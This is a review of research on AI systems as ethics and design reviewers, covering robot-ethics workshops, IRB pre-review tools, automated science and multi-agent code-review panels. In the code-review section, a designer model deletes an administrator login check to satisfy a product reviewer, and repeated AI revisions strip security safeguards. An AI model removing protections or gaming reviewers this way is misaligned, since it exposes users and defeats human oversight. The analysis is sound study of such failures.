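*GPT versus Humans* (Rousi, Mäkitalo and colleagues, 2024) compared the concerns that people and AI agents raised about robots that use language models to work together. Eleven researchers from fields including robotics, cognitive science and social ethics attended one or both of two workshops. They imagined a home with two robot vacuum cleaners of the same brand and a new robot arm from another company. In a third workshop, two teams of three GPT-3.5 agents discussed the subject for 5 and 15 rounds.

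In the first workshop, 28% of the researchers' points were about communication and 16% about cooperation. They worried that a company might design its robots to withhold information from a rival's robots, give them false information or physically block their way. They also worried that robots might exchange messages their owners couldn't understand. In the second workshop, the researchers also raised planned obsolescence, in which a company designs a product to wear out or become outdated.

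The agents produced 103 ideas, most on topics familiar from published AI ethics guidelines, such as privacy, bias, accountability and transparency. They gave much less attention to corporate misconduct. They also raised job losses, military use and the danger of depending too much on technology, the last of which the researchers had not mentioned. One of their themes was "ethical considerations", which repeats the assignment. Neither the people nor the agents raised deepfakes.

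The agents were also polite. Each thanked the previous speaker, praised the ideas, offered some constructive criticism and added new ideas. One agent, for example, approved of a point about accountability and asked for case studies. This kind of criticism adds to a list but seldom removes anything from it. The agents also moved quickly from problems to solutions, such as audits and public education, even when their task was to identify concerns.

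A seventh agent judged the teams and chose the one that had talked for 15 rounds, mainly because its answers were more detailed. When the researchers had given one team a narrower task, the judge always preferred the other team for its more comprehensive understanding. The judge therefore seems to have rewarded breadth, which is a bad incentive for a reviewer that already tends to be generic.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the agents. The researchers had a specific household to think about and two days for their first workshop, while the agents received only a general instruction to build a team of cooperating language models, so some of the difference may come from the assignment. GPT-3.5 is also very old, so the results are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often a current model would make the same mistakes.

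### AI help with impact assessments

Newer studies have mostly tested whether AI helps people review a design, and the results are more encouraging. In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people who build AI products but are not privacy experts to write a privacy impact assessment. This is a structured report on how a product could violate people's privacy and what to do about it. The products were a meeting assistant that writes summaries and a social media feature that chooses who can see a post. Half the participants used a template, and the other half followed the same steps with suggestions from a language model.

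Thirteen privacy experts rated the reports without knowing which version the writer had used. On a six-point scale, the risks in the AI-assisted reports scored 5.09 for relevance, and those in the other reports scored 4.06. The AI-assisted plans for reducing the risks also scored higher for being specific to the product (4.96 against 3.46) and for practicality (4.42 against 3.42). The AI group did significantly better on every measure. But the two groups of writers found their tools about equally useful, so surveying only the writers would not have revealed the difference in quality.

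The experts rated only the three risks that each participant chose to report, so the study measures something closer to precision than recall. It also included no reports written by experts. Participants decided which of the model's suggestions to keep. One dismissed the suggestion to "obtain consent" as too obvious to deserve credit, while another worried that less experienced colleagues would accept whatever the model wrote.

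*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025; "RAI" means responsible AI) describes a system meant to interest people who normally ignore ethics reviews. It writes short stories about how a product could do serious and unexpected harm. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance of the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until a disabled employee gets trapped inside. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary AI-written ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The harms they found aren't necessarily likely, though, and the system selects for severe and surprising stories, so someone still has to decide which harms justify changing the design.

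Two benchmarks suggest very different levels of performance for a model working without a person. In *UDHRBench* (2026), an AI judge checked chatbot answers for conflicts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and scored 89.8% against expert labels on a measure that combines precision and recall. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), leading models analysed scenarios that human rights lawyers and practitioners had checked, and got only about 50–57% right. Their results varied considerably between runs. On the questions with fixed answers, they did worst at recognising that someone had violated an obligation.

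The second task is probably closer to design review, because a design reviewer has to work out from a description what would happen and whose rights it would affect. A chatbot's answer already contains the objectionable conclusion.

### Whether an imperfect reviewer is better than none

Many designs get no serious ethics review, which is the argument for using these reviewers anyway. At a technology organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed in 2023, staff largely ignored the templates for assessing ethical risks. One data scientist skipped the section on fairness, and one developer said she would use the templates only if she had to. MALEA can produce a first draft in minutes, and even an old model raised relevant issues that a researcher who knew the system had not raised.

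Suppose 100 projects have ten foreseeable harms each, and only 20 of the teams consult the people affected. If each consultation reveals eight harms, the teams find 160 of the 1,000. An AI reviewer that found five harms in every project would find 500, so the total would rise even if all 20 teams stopped consulting anyone. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why critics can't object only that the reviewer misses many harms. They also have to argue that it finds the wrong harms, or that its approval causes harm.

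Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers find the wrong harms. The agents in the robot study repeated well-known guidelines and largely overlooked how rival companies might behave. Nahar and colleagues also found that stories generated from a simple prompt were usually generic. Better information about the product should help. The tool Farsight searches for reports of past incidents that resemble the planned application, and *RiskLens* (2026) ranks such incidents by how closely their technical and practical details match a product. Past incidents make the concerns more concrete, but they help less with harms that nobody has reported yet.

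A model is sometimes specific without such help. One response about the sign-language app asked for training videos of women in hijabs and niqabs, but the model didn't mention them consistently when Yamani and colleagues repeated the prompt. A company that ran the review only once might miss the issue.

Critics also object that the reviewer reflects its makers' values. Some of these are visible, such as MALEA's restriction to three themes, and a company can change them by editing the prompt. Values learned in training are harder to find. Rousi and colleagues suggest that a corporate bias may explain why the agents didn't mention corporate misconduct, although their experiment can't rule out the vague assignment as the cause.

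Human reviewers also have their own values, and a model may follow common opinion quite well where one exists. In contested cases, however, a reviewer that gives one confident answer is in effect taking a side. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), whose title refers to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, found that a model looking for human rights violations agreed with the final human labels 91% of the time. Most of the model's errors were in complex cases that the human annotators also interpreted differently.

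Researchers have also explored whether a model can speak for the people affected. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) describes a system that plays each group in turn, such as the doctors and patients who would use a diagnostic assistant, and points out where their concerns conflict. *The Empty Chair* (2025) tested AI characters that voiced missing perspectives in a student assembly. The characters' points seemed plausible and helped participants consider other views. But the researchers didn't ask the people the characters represented, such as local business owners, whether they agreed.

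Plausibility to outsiders is a poor test here, because teams consult people to learn what outsiders don't know. A Deaf person might object to being filmed at a help desk, or prefer a human interpreter in a hospital however accurate the app is. A simulated Deaf user might say so too, but a team couldn't tell whether this was a common view without asking Deaf people. The defensible use of these characters is to help a team decide whom to consult and what to ask.

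The objection about legitimacy applies even to a reviewer that finds real problems. A completed review gives a company something to show customers and regulators, who may assume it involved more thought than it did. Yamani and colleagues warn that a company could use a tool like theirs for "ethics-washing", to satisfy regulators or improve its image without consulting anyone. In MALEA, "approved from an ethics point of view" means only that a language model had no further suggestions about three themes.

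People produce empty reviews as well. One team in the organisation that Nahar and colleagues studied filled in its templates after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied. Discussing Meta's plan to automate risk reviews, Zvika Krieger, the company's former director of responsible innovation, said that self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks" (NPR report, carried by The Public's Radio). AI makes the problem worse mainly by making the paperwork so easy to produce. A few pages of boilerplate might once have looked suspicious, but a model can produce hundreds of specific requirements, with numbers and deadlines, that nobody has considered.

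Meta says it audits the automated decisions on projects that people don't assess. According to IAPP, each decision lists risks and the measures the product team must take before launch. Audits can catch bad decisions if the auditors look for harms the system left out, but not if they only check that teams took the listed measures.

Yamani and colleagues rely on placeholders and mandatory human review, which they admit solve only part of the problem. A placeholder forces someone to enter a number, but that person may be a rushed programmer who consults nobody. A company could address more of the objection by publishing the requirements, the test results and a list of the people it consulted along with any approval, so that outsiders could judge how much the approval is worth.

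## Ethics review of research protocols

Research on people has an established ethics reviewer, which most software projects lack. It is usually called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US and a research ethics committee in the UK. Researchers submit a protocol, the plan for their study, and can't start until the board approves it. Anyone testing an AI protocol reviewer can therefore compare it with human reviewers, though these reviewers often disagree.

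### What a board checks

Besides weighing risks against benefits, a board checks that participants will understand the study and agree to it freely, that the researchers will protect participants' private information, and that participants are selected fairly. A study shouldn't, for example, recruit poor patients just because they are easy to reach. Boards also look at the scientific design, because a badly designed study exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge.

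*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes how research ethics committees work in England. A committee has up to 18 members, including medical experts and lay people, and considers about six studies in a four-hour meeting, or roughly 40 minutes each. It can approve or reject a study, but more often it gives a provisional opinion with a list of changes. In the US, some low-risk studies are exempt, others get an expedited review, and the full board considers the rest.

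### How much boards disagree

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same protocol to 12 UK committees, whose members didn't know that others were reviewing it. The trial would compare feeding premature babies during blood transfusions with pausing their feeds. Both practices were already common in hospitals, so the researchers proposed to enrol every eligible baby unless the parents opted out. Nine committees approved the trial, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

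Trace and Kolstoe compared these reviews with two exercises in which other groups of English committees each reviewed a single application. For each committee, they calculated the share of its topics that more than half of the committees raised.

| Study | Committees | Verdicts | Average share of topics that most committees discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies during transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 32% |
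| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 23% |
| Sleep boxes for newborns who share a bed with a parent | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 35% |

Two committees picked at random would have reached different verdicts about 41% of the time on the first study, 51% on the second and 39% on the third. All three studies raised contentious issues, so committees probably agree more on less contentious studies. In the herbal medicine and sleep box exercises, the committees also couldn't question the researchers, who might have answered some of the objections. The topic score is also flawed, because a committee that notices a serious problem the others missed gets a lower score. But much of the variation was trivial. Most of the less common topics in the herbal medicine reviews were administrative, such as the wording of information sheets.

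US boards also differ on how much scrutiny a study needs. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes a study of infections at 68 hospitals. The researchers believed it qualified for expedited review, but 14 hospitals considered it exempt and 12 required a full board review. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) reports that 11 of the 14 sites in another study required documented consent. Part of the reason is that experts disagree about what counts as "minimal risk". Those consulted for *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* disagreed about how the term applies to research that uses only existing databases.

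An AI reviewer that disagreed with a particular committee on four in ten contentious studies would therefore be about as consistent with it as another committee, but might not be as good. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* explains that it is hard to measure how well a board protects people, because researchers would need a comparison group who took part in risky studies that nobody had reviewed. One committee's list of concerns is also a weak ground truth, because most of the topics on it would not come up at most other committees.

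### Three jobs for an AI reviewer

An AI model could check that an application is complete, check its documents against written rules, or judge whether a risk is acceptable. In the trial with premature babies, for example, a simple program can confirm that the application includes an information sheet for parents.

It is harder to decide whether the sheet follows the official guidance. One committee asked the researchers to rewrite their two-page sheet to match the guidance, but accepted the short version after the researchers explained that the guidance wasn't mandatory, that people tend to understand longer sheets less well, and that parents had helped with the design. The committees disagreed about whether a parent's silence counts as consent, which is an ethical judgement.

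#### Finding information in the documents

Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested how well GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract the aims and background, the design, and the risks and benefits from Japanese research documents, a skill that any completeness check requires. Each model made ten attempts. Both got the design and the risks and benefits right every time. GPT-4o got the aims and background fully right in eight attempts and GPT-4 in three, and both were partly right in the rest.

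One person graded the answers against the original text, without a reference set of correct answers or a comparison with human reviewers. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact scores matter little now. The task also required only information that was in the documents, whereas checking a protocol for completeness requires noticing what is missing. Fukataki and colleagues deliberately left testing the models' ability to judge a protocol for later work.

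The prompt affected what GPT-4o listed as a benefit. With a detailed prompt, it always listed the same two benefits to participants, better follow-up care and more treatment options. With a standard prompt, it listed between three and eight, and these sometimes included protection of personal information and compensation for health risks. Those are safeguards against harms that the study could cause. A board member who relied on the longer list could overestimate how much participants would benefit.

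#### Checking against written rules

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested three assistants on participant information sheets from six clinical trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot answered 32 standard queries about whether the sheets met the standards of the UK's Health Research Authority. Two reviewers, who didn't know which assistant had written each answer, rated 77.6% of Claude's answers "very good", compared with 56.7% of ChatGPT's and 45.2% of Copilot's. Claude also found the most departures from the guidance and made up the least. These assistants are now old, and ranking them doesn't show how many departures all three missed.

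A larger and more recent test comes from the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to work out what consent forms allow a company to do with participants' data after a trial. A search program retrieved relevant passages from each form, and the model answered 21 questions, such as whether outside researchers could use the data. On 438 forms, 81.6% of its answers were correct. After experts revised the prompts three times, accuracy reached 92.1% on 104 new forms. The system took about two minutes per form, compared with seven for manual review.

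These averages hide the model's poor performance on one question, which was whether the form contained any other restriction on reusing the data. Of the 488 forms used to validate the system, 108 contained one. The model found ten of these and wrongly reported restrictions in 43 other forms, so its recall was 9% and its precision 19%. Its accuracy on this question was still 71% because most forms had no such restriction, but always answering "no" would have scored 78%.

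For participants, a missed restriction is the more serious mistake, because the company might use their data in a way they hadn't agreed to. Accuracy on this question rose to 84% in the last round, but accuracy can rise without the model finding more of the restrictions. Accuracy fell on the question of whether the company could use the data to learn about any medicine, from 80% with the original prompts to 60% after the last revision.

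The model answered all 21 questions correctly for 186 of the 488 forms, or 38%. If its errors had been spread at random, only about 10% of the forms would have had none, so the errors were concentrated in certain forms. The model was fully correct on 32 of 39 Polish forms but only six of 51 from South Korea and one of 15 from Japan. A company that knew this could send forms from those two countries straight to a human reviewer.

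The true accuracy may be somewhat lower, because the experts could see the model's answers when they set the correct ones for the validation forms. The test also covers only what a form permits, and not whether people should be asked to sign it, which an ethics board has to decide.

#### Judging the risks

*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, by Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, comes closest to testing ethical judgement. A research group had proposed to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about beauty products made by or for young girls, and to analyse how the language in them had changed. Two ethicists reviewed the proposal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times, with nearly the same instructions.

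The two ethicists raised 12 issues in total, but only three in common: bias in the data, privacy and the vulnerability of children. All ten AI reports raised these three, and all discussed whether the researchers could justify not asking for consent, which only one ethicist had mentioned. The instructions for both people and models listed privacy, consent and vulnerable groups as common categories, which made some of these issues easy to find. Seven AI reports raised data security, which neither ethicist mentioned.

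One ethicist asked whether the project counted as research on human subjects, which helps determine what rules apply, but none of the AI reports included this question. Bias in the selection of subjects appeared in every GPT-4o report but in none of Claude's, so another Claude run would probably have missed it too.

Every AI report listed between six and nine issues. Hey and colleagues suspect that the number reflects the usual length of a chatbot's answer more than the proposal, and point out that a good review may find no issues. They had only one proposal, so they couldn't test whether the models would list as many issues for a harmless study. The models also didn't have to give a verdict. It is much easier to notice that children are vulnerable than to decide whether the research is valuable enough to justify collecting their videos without consent.

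All these tests used models released by the spring of 2025, and current ones would probably do better. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, the somewhat newer ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed moderately with experts about the quality of research abstracts, but their ratings were much less reliable on subjective criteria. That study concerned scientific quality, so it is only indirect evidence about ethics.

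Hey and colleagues see the most promise in giving researchers advice while they are still planning a study. This would matter most where good advice is scarce. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) presents a prototype for the social sciences and humanities, where rules designed for medical research often fit badly and some researchers have no access to a board with the right expertise.

### A model for each board

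Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, propose that ethics boards use models adapted to their own work. Developers would start with an existing model, perhaps one that runs on the institution's computers to keep protocols confidential. They would fine-tune it on research ethics literature and regulations, then on the board's policies, past applications and decisions. The model could also search these records during a review. Before using the model, the board would compare its recommendations with past decisions. Once it was in use, developers would keep retraining it on cases where board members had disagreed with it.

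The model would screen applications for missing information and suggest a level of scrutiny. It would also draft a preliminary report with a tentative assessment of risks and benefits, look up precedents during meetings, and warn the board when a proposed decision departed from earlier ones. People would still make every final decision, but a warning could change what they decide. In an interview with Spirit of Science Policy's *Chat-IRB?*, one of the paper's co-authors counts these warnings among the model's more substantive uses.

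The tool is so far only a proposal, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for pilot studies. The search function may be the most useful part, because boards often have no searchable record of their past decisions and can contradict themselves without knowing it. Finding similar cases would help even if the model's judgement were poor.

Training on past decisions is riskier. If two committees disagree about opt-out consent, models trained on their records would probably learn to disagree about it too, and each would look accurate when tested against its own committee's decisions. Such models could make each committee more consistent over time without reducing the differences between committees. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge this for social research, where risks such as damage to reputation are often subjective.

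The retraining could also hide the model's mistakes. If members read its report before they decide, they may adopt an error in it. The final decision would then match the recommendation, so the developers would see no error to correct. Members could avoid this by recording their own views first.

### Objections to AI on ethics boards

Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that board members will defer to a model that seems logical and authoritative, and will think less about the ethics themselves if they believe it has already done the difficult analysis. Over time, they could lose the skills that make their oversight valuable. *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* says that boards and researchers already rely on each other in a similar way. Researchers may assume that the board will catch ethical errors, while the board may assume that the researchers have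 thought the study through. Both could also come to rely on an AI reviewer.

Hey and colleagues consider the loss of skill a small risk for researchers because they already do little ethical reflection. This reasoning is less reassuring for board members, since ethical reflection is their job.

Ethics committees spend some of their time on matters that need no expertise in ethics. In the sleep box exercise, 12 of the 20 committees commented on typing errors, grammar, formatting or titles in the information sheet. If a model caught these problems before the meeting, members could spend more of their 40 minutes on the risks to babies.

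This works only if boards spend the time they save on deliberation, and commercial boards have a reason not to. IFP, a US think tank, notes that independent boards compete on speed and service while meeting the same federal requirements as university boards. It presents this as an advantage for researchers, who can otherwise be stuck with a slow board at their own institution. Critics quoted in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) fear that commercial boards would use AI to put efficiency ahead of thoroughness. A board could meet every formal requirement and still give each study less thought, and its customers would mostly notice the faster approval. There is no good evidence yet on whether this happens. At least one company in this business, Advarra, wants clearer rules for using AI (*New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight*, 2026).

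### When AI also designs the experiment

In automated research, an AI model also designs the study. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas for machine learning research, writes and runs the experiments, and produces a paper. One of the three papers the team submitted to a conference workshop scored high enough for acceptance.

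Before the experiments begin, the system discards ideas that are too similar to published work, but the workflow has no ethics review at this stage. An Automated Reviewer later scores the finished paper's soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, but not its ethics. It also lists the paper's strengths and weaknesses and decides whether to accept it. It reviews the paper five times, and a final review combines the results.

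The Automated Reviewer would be lenient even as a check on quality. Lu and colleagues tested it on conference papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. It also rejected only 17% of the accepted papers, compared with 52% for the human reviewers. Its average accuracy across the two groups is therefore 66%, the same as the human reviewers', although it lets through many more of the papers that the conference rejected.

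The ethical safeguards in the project came from people. The University of British Columbia's board approved the experiment of submitting AI-written papers to the workshop, the organisers gave permission, and the team decided in advance to withdraw the papers afterwards. Team members also chose which of the system's outputs to develop, but their criteria were relevance to the workshop's topic, working code and correct formatting. None of these steps was an ethics review of each experiment the system designed. Lu and colleagues list unethical or dangerous experiments among the risks of automated research.

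The AI Scientist's experiments run entirely on computers, which limits the physical danger. But the study of girls' beauty videos also needed only a computer, and it raised serious questions about children's privacy. Lu and colleagues suggest that the same approach could extend to automated chemistry laboratories. A review of the finished paper would come too late to prevent an accident in such a laboratory.

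Other systems include more checks, though not always at the right time. SafeScientist's ethics reviewer also sees only the finished paper, so the system relies on its other safety mechanisms to prevent harm. The agents that review designs for tiny biological robots can find problems at a better time, before the robots are built.

The designer model can also refuse unethical requests. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models turn down requests for scientific misconduct or questionable research practices and suggest an ethical alternative. Such refusals help protect against users who want to fabricate data, but a model that would never fabricate data could still design an honest experiment that exposes people to an unacceptable risk.

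## Panels of reviewers and repeated revision

Many review systems give the same design to a panel of AI reviewers with different roles. Their findings may overlap or conflict, and some will be wrong, so the system needs a way to combine them into one decision or one list of changes. It has to do this again after each revision. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from software.

### Combining the findings

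The simplest method is to pool every finding in one list and send it to the designer model. No findings are lost, but the list may contain duplicates and false alarms, and the designer model has to resolve any conflicts between findings.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialists examine a code change for problems with security, performance, documentation and so on. A coordinator, which runs on a more capable model than the specialists, then removes duplicate findings, drops those that look speculative or wrong, and reads the source code when a finding is uncertain. It then follows a written rule, under which one critical finding blocks the change but a single warning in an otherwise clean change does not.

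To save money, Cloudflare's system gives a change of ten lines or fewer to one general reviewer, unless a file's name or location suggests that the change concerns security. This seems risky, because several of the flaws that Claude Opus 4.7 missed in Airbnb's test came from small changes.

Reviewers with the same job can vote on a design. Suppose three reviewers make their mistakes independently, and each catches 60% of flawed designs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, like the reviewer in the earlier example of 1,000 designs.

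| Rule for rejecting a design | Recall | Sound designs rejected | Precision if 5% of designs are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects (no panel) | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| Any of the three objects | 94% | 27% | 15% |
| At least two object | 65% | 3% | 55% |
| All three object | 22% | 0.1% | 92% |

Real reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, so a real panel would usually gain less than this. Voting also makes little sense among specialists. If only the security reviewer looks for missing login checks, a rule requiring a second objection would discard that reviewer's correct findings.

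*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes an alternative to counting votes. Three reviewers examine a code change without seeing each other's reports, and a fourth model makes the decision. If the reviewers disagree, the fourth model is prompted to prefer the position with concrete evidence about the code, so one reviewer who can point to a faulty line could prevail over two who can't.

### Anthropic's Code Review

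Anthropic's product, released in March 2026, runs several agents in parallel. According to Anthropic's documentation, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a separate verification step checks each suspected problem against how the code behaves. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. The product never blocks a change by itself.

Anthropic reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that under 1% of findings were marked incorrect. These figures don't count missed flaws, including any real problems that the verification step wrongly discarded. They also don't show how much the panel or the verification contributed, because Anthropic gives no results for a single agent or for the same agents without verification.

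By its figures, the agents report fewer findings per line in large changes than in small ones. Changes of more than 1,000 lines get an average of 7.5 findings, which is under 7.5 per 1,000 lines. Changes of fewer than 50 lines get an average of 0.5, which is over 10 per 1,000 lines. Perhaps the agents miss more in large changes, or perhaps large changes contain more routine code with little to find.

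*OpenCodeReview* (2026) gives some evidence that filtering helps. It describes a reviewer with a separate module that removes comments contradicted by the code change. On 200 pull requests, the reviewer's precision was 25% to 38%, depending on the underlying model, compared with 7% to 16% for Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. In one setup, Claude Code wrote 4,580 comments, or about 23 per pull request, and had a recall of 29%. The best version of OpenCodeReview had a recall of only 20%, but a third of its comments were correct. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

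Organisations may not need a panel. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, compared a code reviewer made up of 18 specialist agents with a single agent that received all the specialists' instructions in one prompt. They repeated the comparison with a second pair of reviewers that could use software tools. Both times, the single agent did about as well as the panel or better, and was simpler and cheaper. But they used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and AI judges scored the comments for qualities such as clarity, relevance and accuracy. The study doesn't show which arrangement would find more security flaws.

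### A panel that removed a login check

Contrast Security asked a designer model to build an administrative endpoint that deletes records from a database. The specification didn't say that users had to log in. Six AI reviewers examined the code, and the designer model revised it twice.

| Version | Who could delete records | What the reviewers reported |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Anyone on the network | No login check and no check of the user's role |
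| First revision | Administrators | Five reviewers satisfied; the product reviewer objected to the login check |
| Second revision | Anyone on the network | Nothing, because the process had ended |

In the first revision, the designer model added a check of the user's signed login token, an administrator field in the user records, and a check of that field before each deletion. The product reviewer had instructions to report anything that went beyond the specification. It labelled the new login requirement a high-severity finding, and the designer model resolved it by deleting the requirement.

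Every model in this process followed its instructions. The product reviewer's finding had the same severity label as a security finding, and the designer model had no rule for choosing between them. The process also kept no record of why the login check was there. Satisfied reviewers add nothing to the list, so once the security reviewers were satisfied, the list may have contained no argument for keeping the check.

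Deletion was also the easiest way to satisfy all the reviewers. Security findings usually require more code, while product findings usually require less. In a human team, the product manager and the security engineer would probably have argued until someone with authority decided, but the designer model had nobody to ask for a decision.

Contrast Security describes a single run and doesn't say how often this happens. A larger experiment shows that repeated revision can remove safeguards even when no reviewers disagree. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, gave models small Python and Java programs and asked for ten rounds of changes, such as new features or better performance. With GPT-4o, a conventional scanner found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of these sequences. When GPT-4o was asked to make the programs more secure, the figure was still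 28.6%.

The scanner also missed some of the damage. In one case, a request to simplify the code led the model to delete the function that checked users' input. The remaining code matched none of the scanner's vulnerability patterns, so the scanner reported nothing new.

Chen and colleagues then tried a method in which one agent lists the functions and checks that protect a program, and a gate rejects revisions that remove the most important ones without an equivalent replacement. In tests with GPT-5 nano, they compared this method with no protection and with a gate that relied on the scanner alone. Claude Opus 4.5 looked for security problems that the scanner couldn't detect.

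| Protection | Sequences that ended with more hidden security problems |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Scanner rejects new vulnerabilities | 20.8% |
| Safeguards locked | 2.1% |

With 96 sequences per method, these percentages correspond to 12, 20 and 2 sequences. The increase with the scanner could easily be chance, but the drop with locked safeguards probably isn't. With locking, however, the model completed only 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% when nothing could reject them.

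### Rules for reviewers who disagree

The Contrast Security case suggests five rules for a panel:

1. No other reviewer can make the designer model remove a security control.
2. Each request for a revision lists the controls already added and the reasons for them.
3. The loop stops after two or three rounds.
4. If the reviewers still disagree, the decision goes to a person. This is called escalation.
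5. The last step is a review, not a revision.

Contrast Security recommends the first, third and fourth, and mentions a list of protected controls as one way to enforce the first. The fifth follows from how its test ended, because another review of the final version would very likely have caught the missing login check, since the panel had caught it in the first draft.

The first rule could also protect a security reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the reviewer demands a login check on a page for resetting forgotten passwords. A product reviewer would be right to object, because the people who need this page can't log in. Under a strict version of the rule, the designer model would have to keep the check and the page would be useless. A more sensible rule would prevent the model from removing such checks on its own but let a person approve the removal.

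Other systems also limit the number of rounds. MALEA, the panel that writes ethics requirements, stops after two rounds. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) recommends letting models revise code alone for at most three rounds before a developer reviews it, because vulnerabilities increase substantially in later rounds. Anthropic suggests telling its reviewer to report only important problems after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't go through seven rounds of comments about style.

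A limit on rounds doesn't settle the disagreement, though. In the deletion case, the specification needed one more sentence about who could use the endpoint. Without it, further rounds would have had the same conflict. A person who knew the system could have written that sentence in a minute.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

In *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, Joshi and Rudow (2026) built escalation into a fixed sequence of reviewers. They tested it on 112 chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm, not on designs, but a company could arrange design reviews the same way.

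The first agent judges whether a reply is medically safe. It can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain", and the system may ask it several times and take the majority answer. Uncertain cases go to a triage agent, which sends them to a specialist in risk or law. If the specialist can't decide either, the case goes to a person. Cases can only move forward, so the process can't repeat indefinitely, as a revision loop can.

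All the agents used GPT-5. The table shows averages over five runs, with a single agent that reasons step by step as the comparison.

| | Single agent | Stages, one answer each | Stages, three answers | Stages, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Cases sent to a person | 17.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Safe replies judged unsafe | 14.8 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
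| Unsafe replies judged safe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The accuracy figures appear to count every case sent to a person as an error, which penalises the single agent for being cautious. Among the cases the models decided themselves, the single agent was right about 84% of the time and the staged versions about 88% to 89%, a much smaller improvement than in the original figures.

The staged review also didn't reduce the most dangerous mistake, passing an unsafe reply as safe. This mistake happened slightly more often, although the numbers are too small to show a real increase. The main benefit was that people had far fewer cases to review, which is useful only if the models can safely decide the rest.

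Asking a model the same question several times helps to detect uncertainty, but a model that is confidently wrong may give the same answer five times, and the case will then never reach a person. Disagreement between reviewers, as in the deletion case, would be a useful second reason to escalate.

### How much further rounds improve a design

*LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (June 2026) compared 12 arrangements of models on eight software architecture tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs. Three AI judges (GPT-OSS, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored them from 1 to 5, with more weight given to the two Claude models' scores. The table shows eight of the arrangements.

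| Arrangement | Score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who demands complete rewrites of weak sections | 4.637 | $0.43 |
| Reviewer from a different model family | 4.606 | $0.27 |
| Panel of three specialists | 4.552 | $0.18 |
| Single draft with no review | 4.514 | $0.08 |
| Designer model refines its own draft | 4.503 | $0.33 |
| Reviewer that is a copy of the designer model | 4.493 | $0.42 |
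| Reviewer who only accepts or rejects | 4.431 | $0.20 |
| Three separate designs merged without a scoring guide | 3.752 | $0.34 |

The best arrangement scored only 0.12 points higher than a single draft and cost more than five times as much. Self-refinement, a reviewer from the same model and an accept-or-reject reviewer all scored slightly lower than the single draft.

Merging three designs did much worse. The merging model received about 25,000 tokens (pieces of text) and wrote only about 5,000, so whole sections shrank to a few bullet points or disappeared. Combining reviewers' findings is therefore probably better than combining finished designs.

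The reviewer that demanded rewrites had five rounds, but the gains levelled off after two or three. In 75% of its runs, it never accepted the design, yet the judges gave the rejected designs high scores, averaging 4.4. Requiring this reviewer's approval would have blocked most of the designs, including many that the judges rated highly.

Only Opus ranked this arrangement first in the paper's scores, although the paper says all three judges did. GPT-OSS and Sonnet gave higher scores to the arrangement with a reviewer from a different model family. GPT-OSS was that reviewer, so it may have favored designs that followed its own advice, but this can't explain Sonnet's scores.

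No human experts scored the designs, so the AI judges may have rewarded designs that discussed more problems, whether or not the proposed solutions would work. The paper reports that requiring rewrites improved security by 0.66 points, but security isn't one of the 12 qualities in its scoring guide. It proposes asking senior engineers to score 50 of the designs, which would be a good test of whether small differences between AI scores mean anything.

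### Designs tuned to pass

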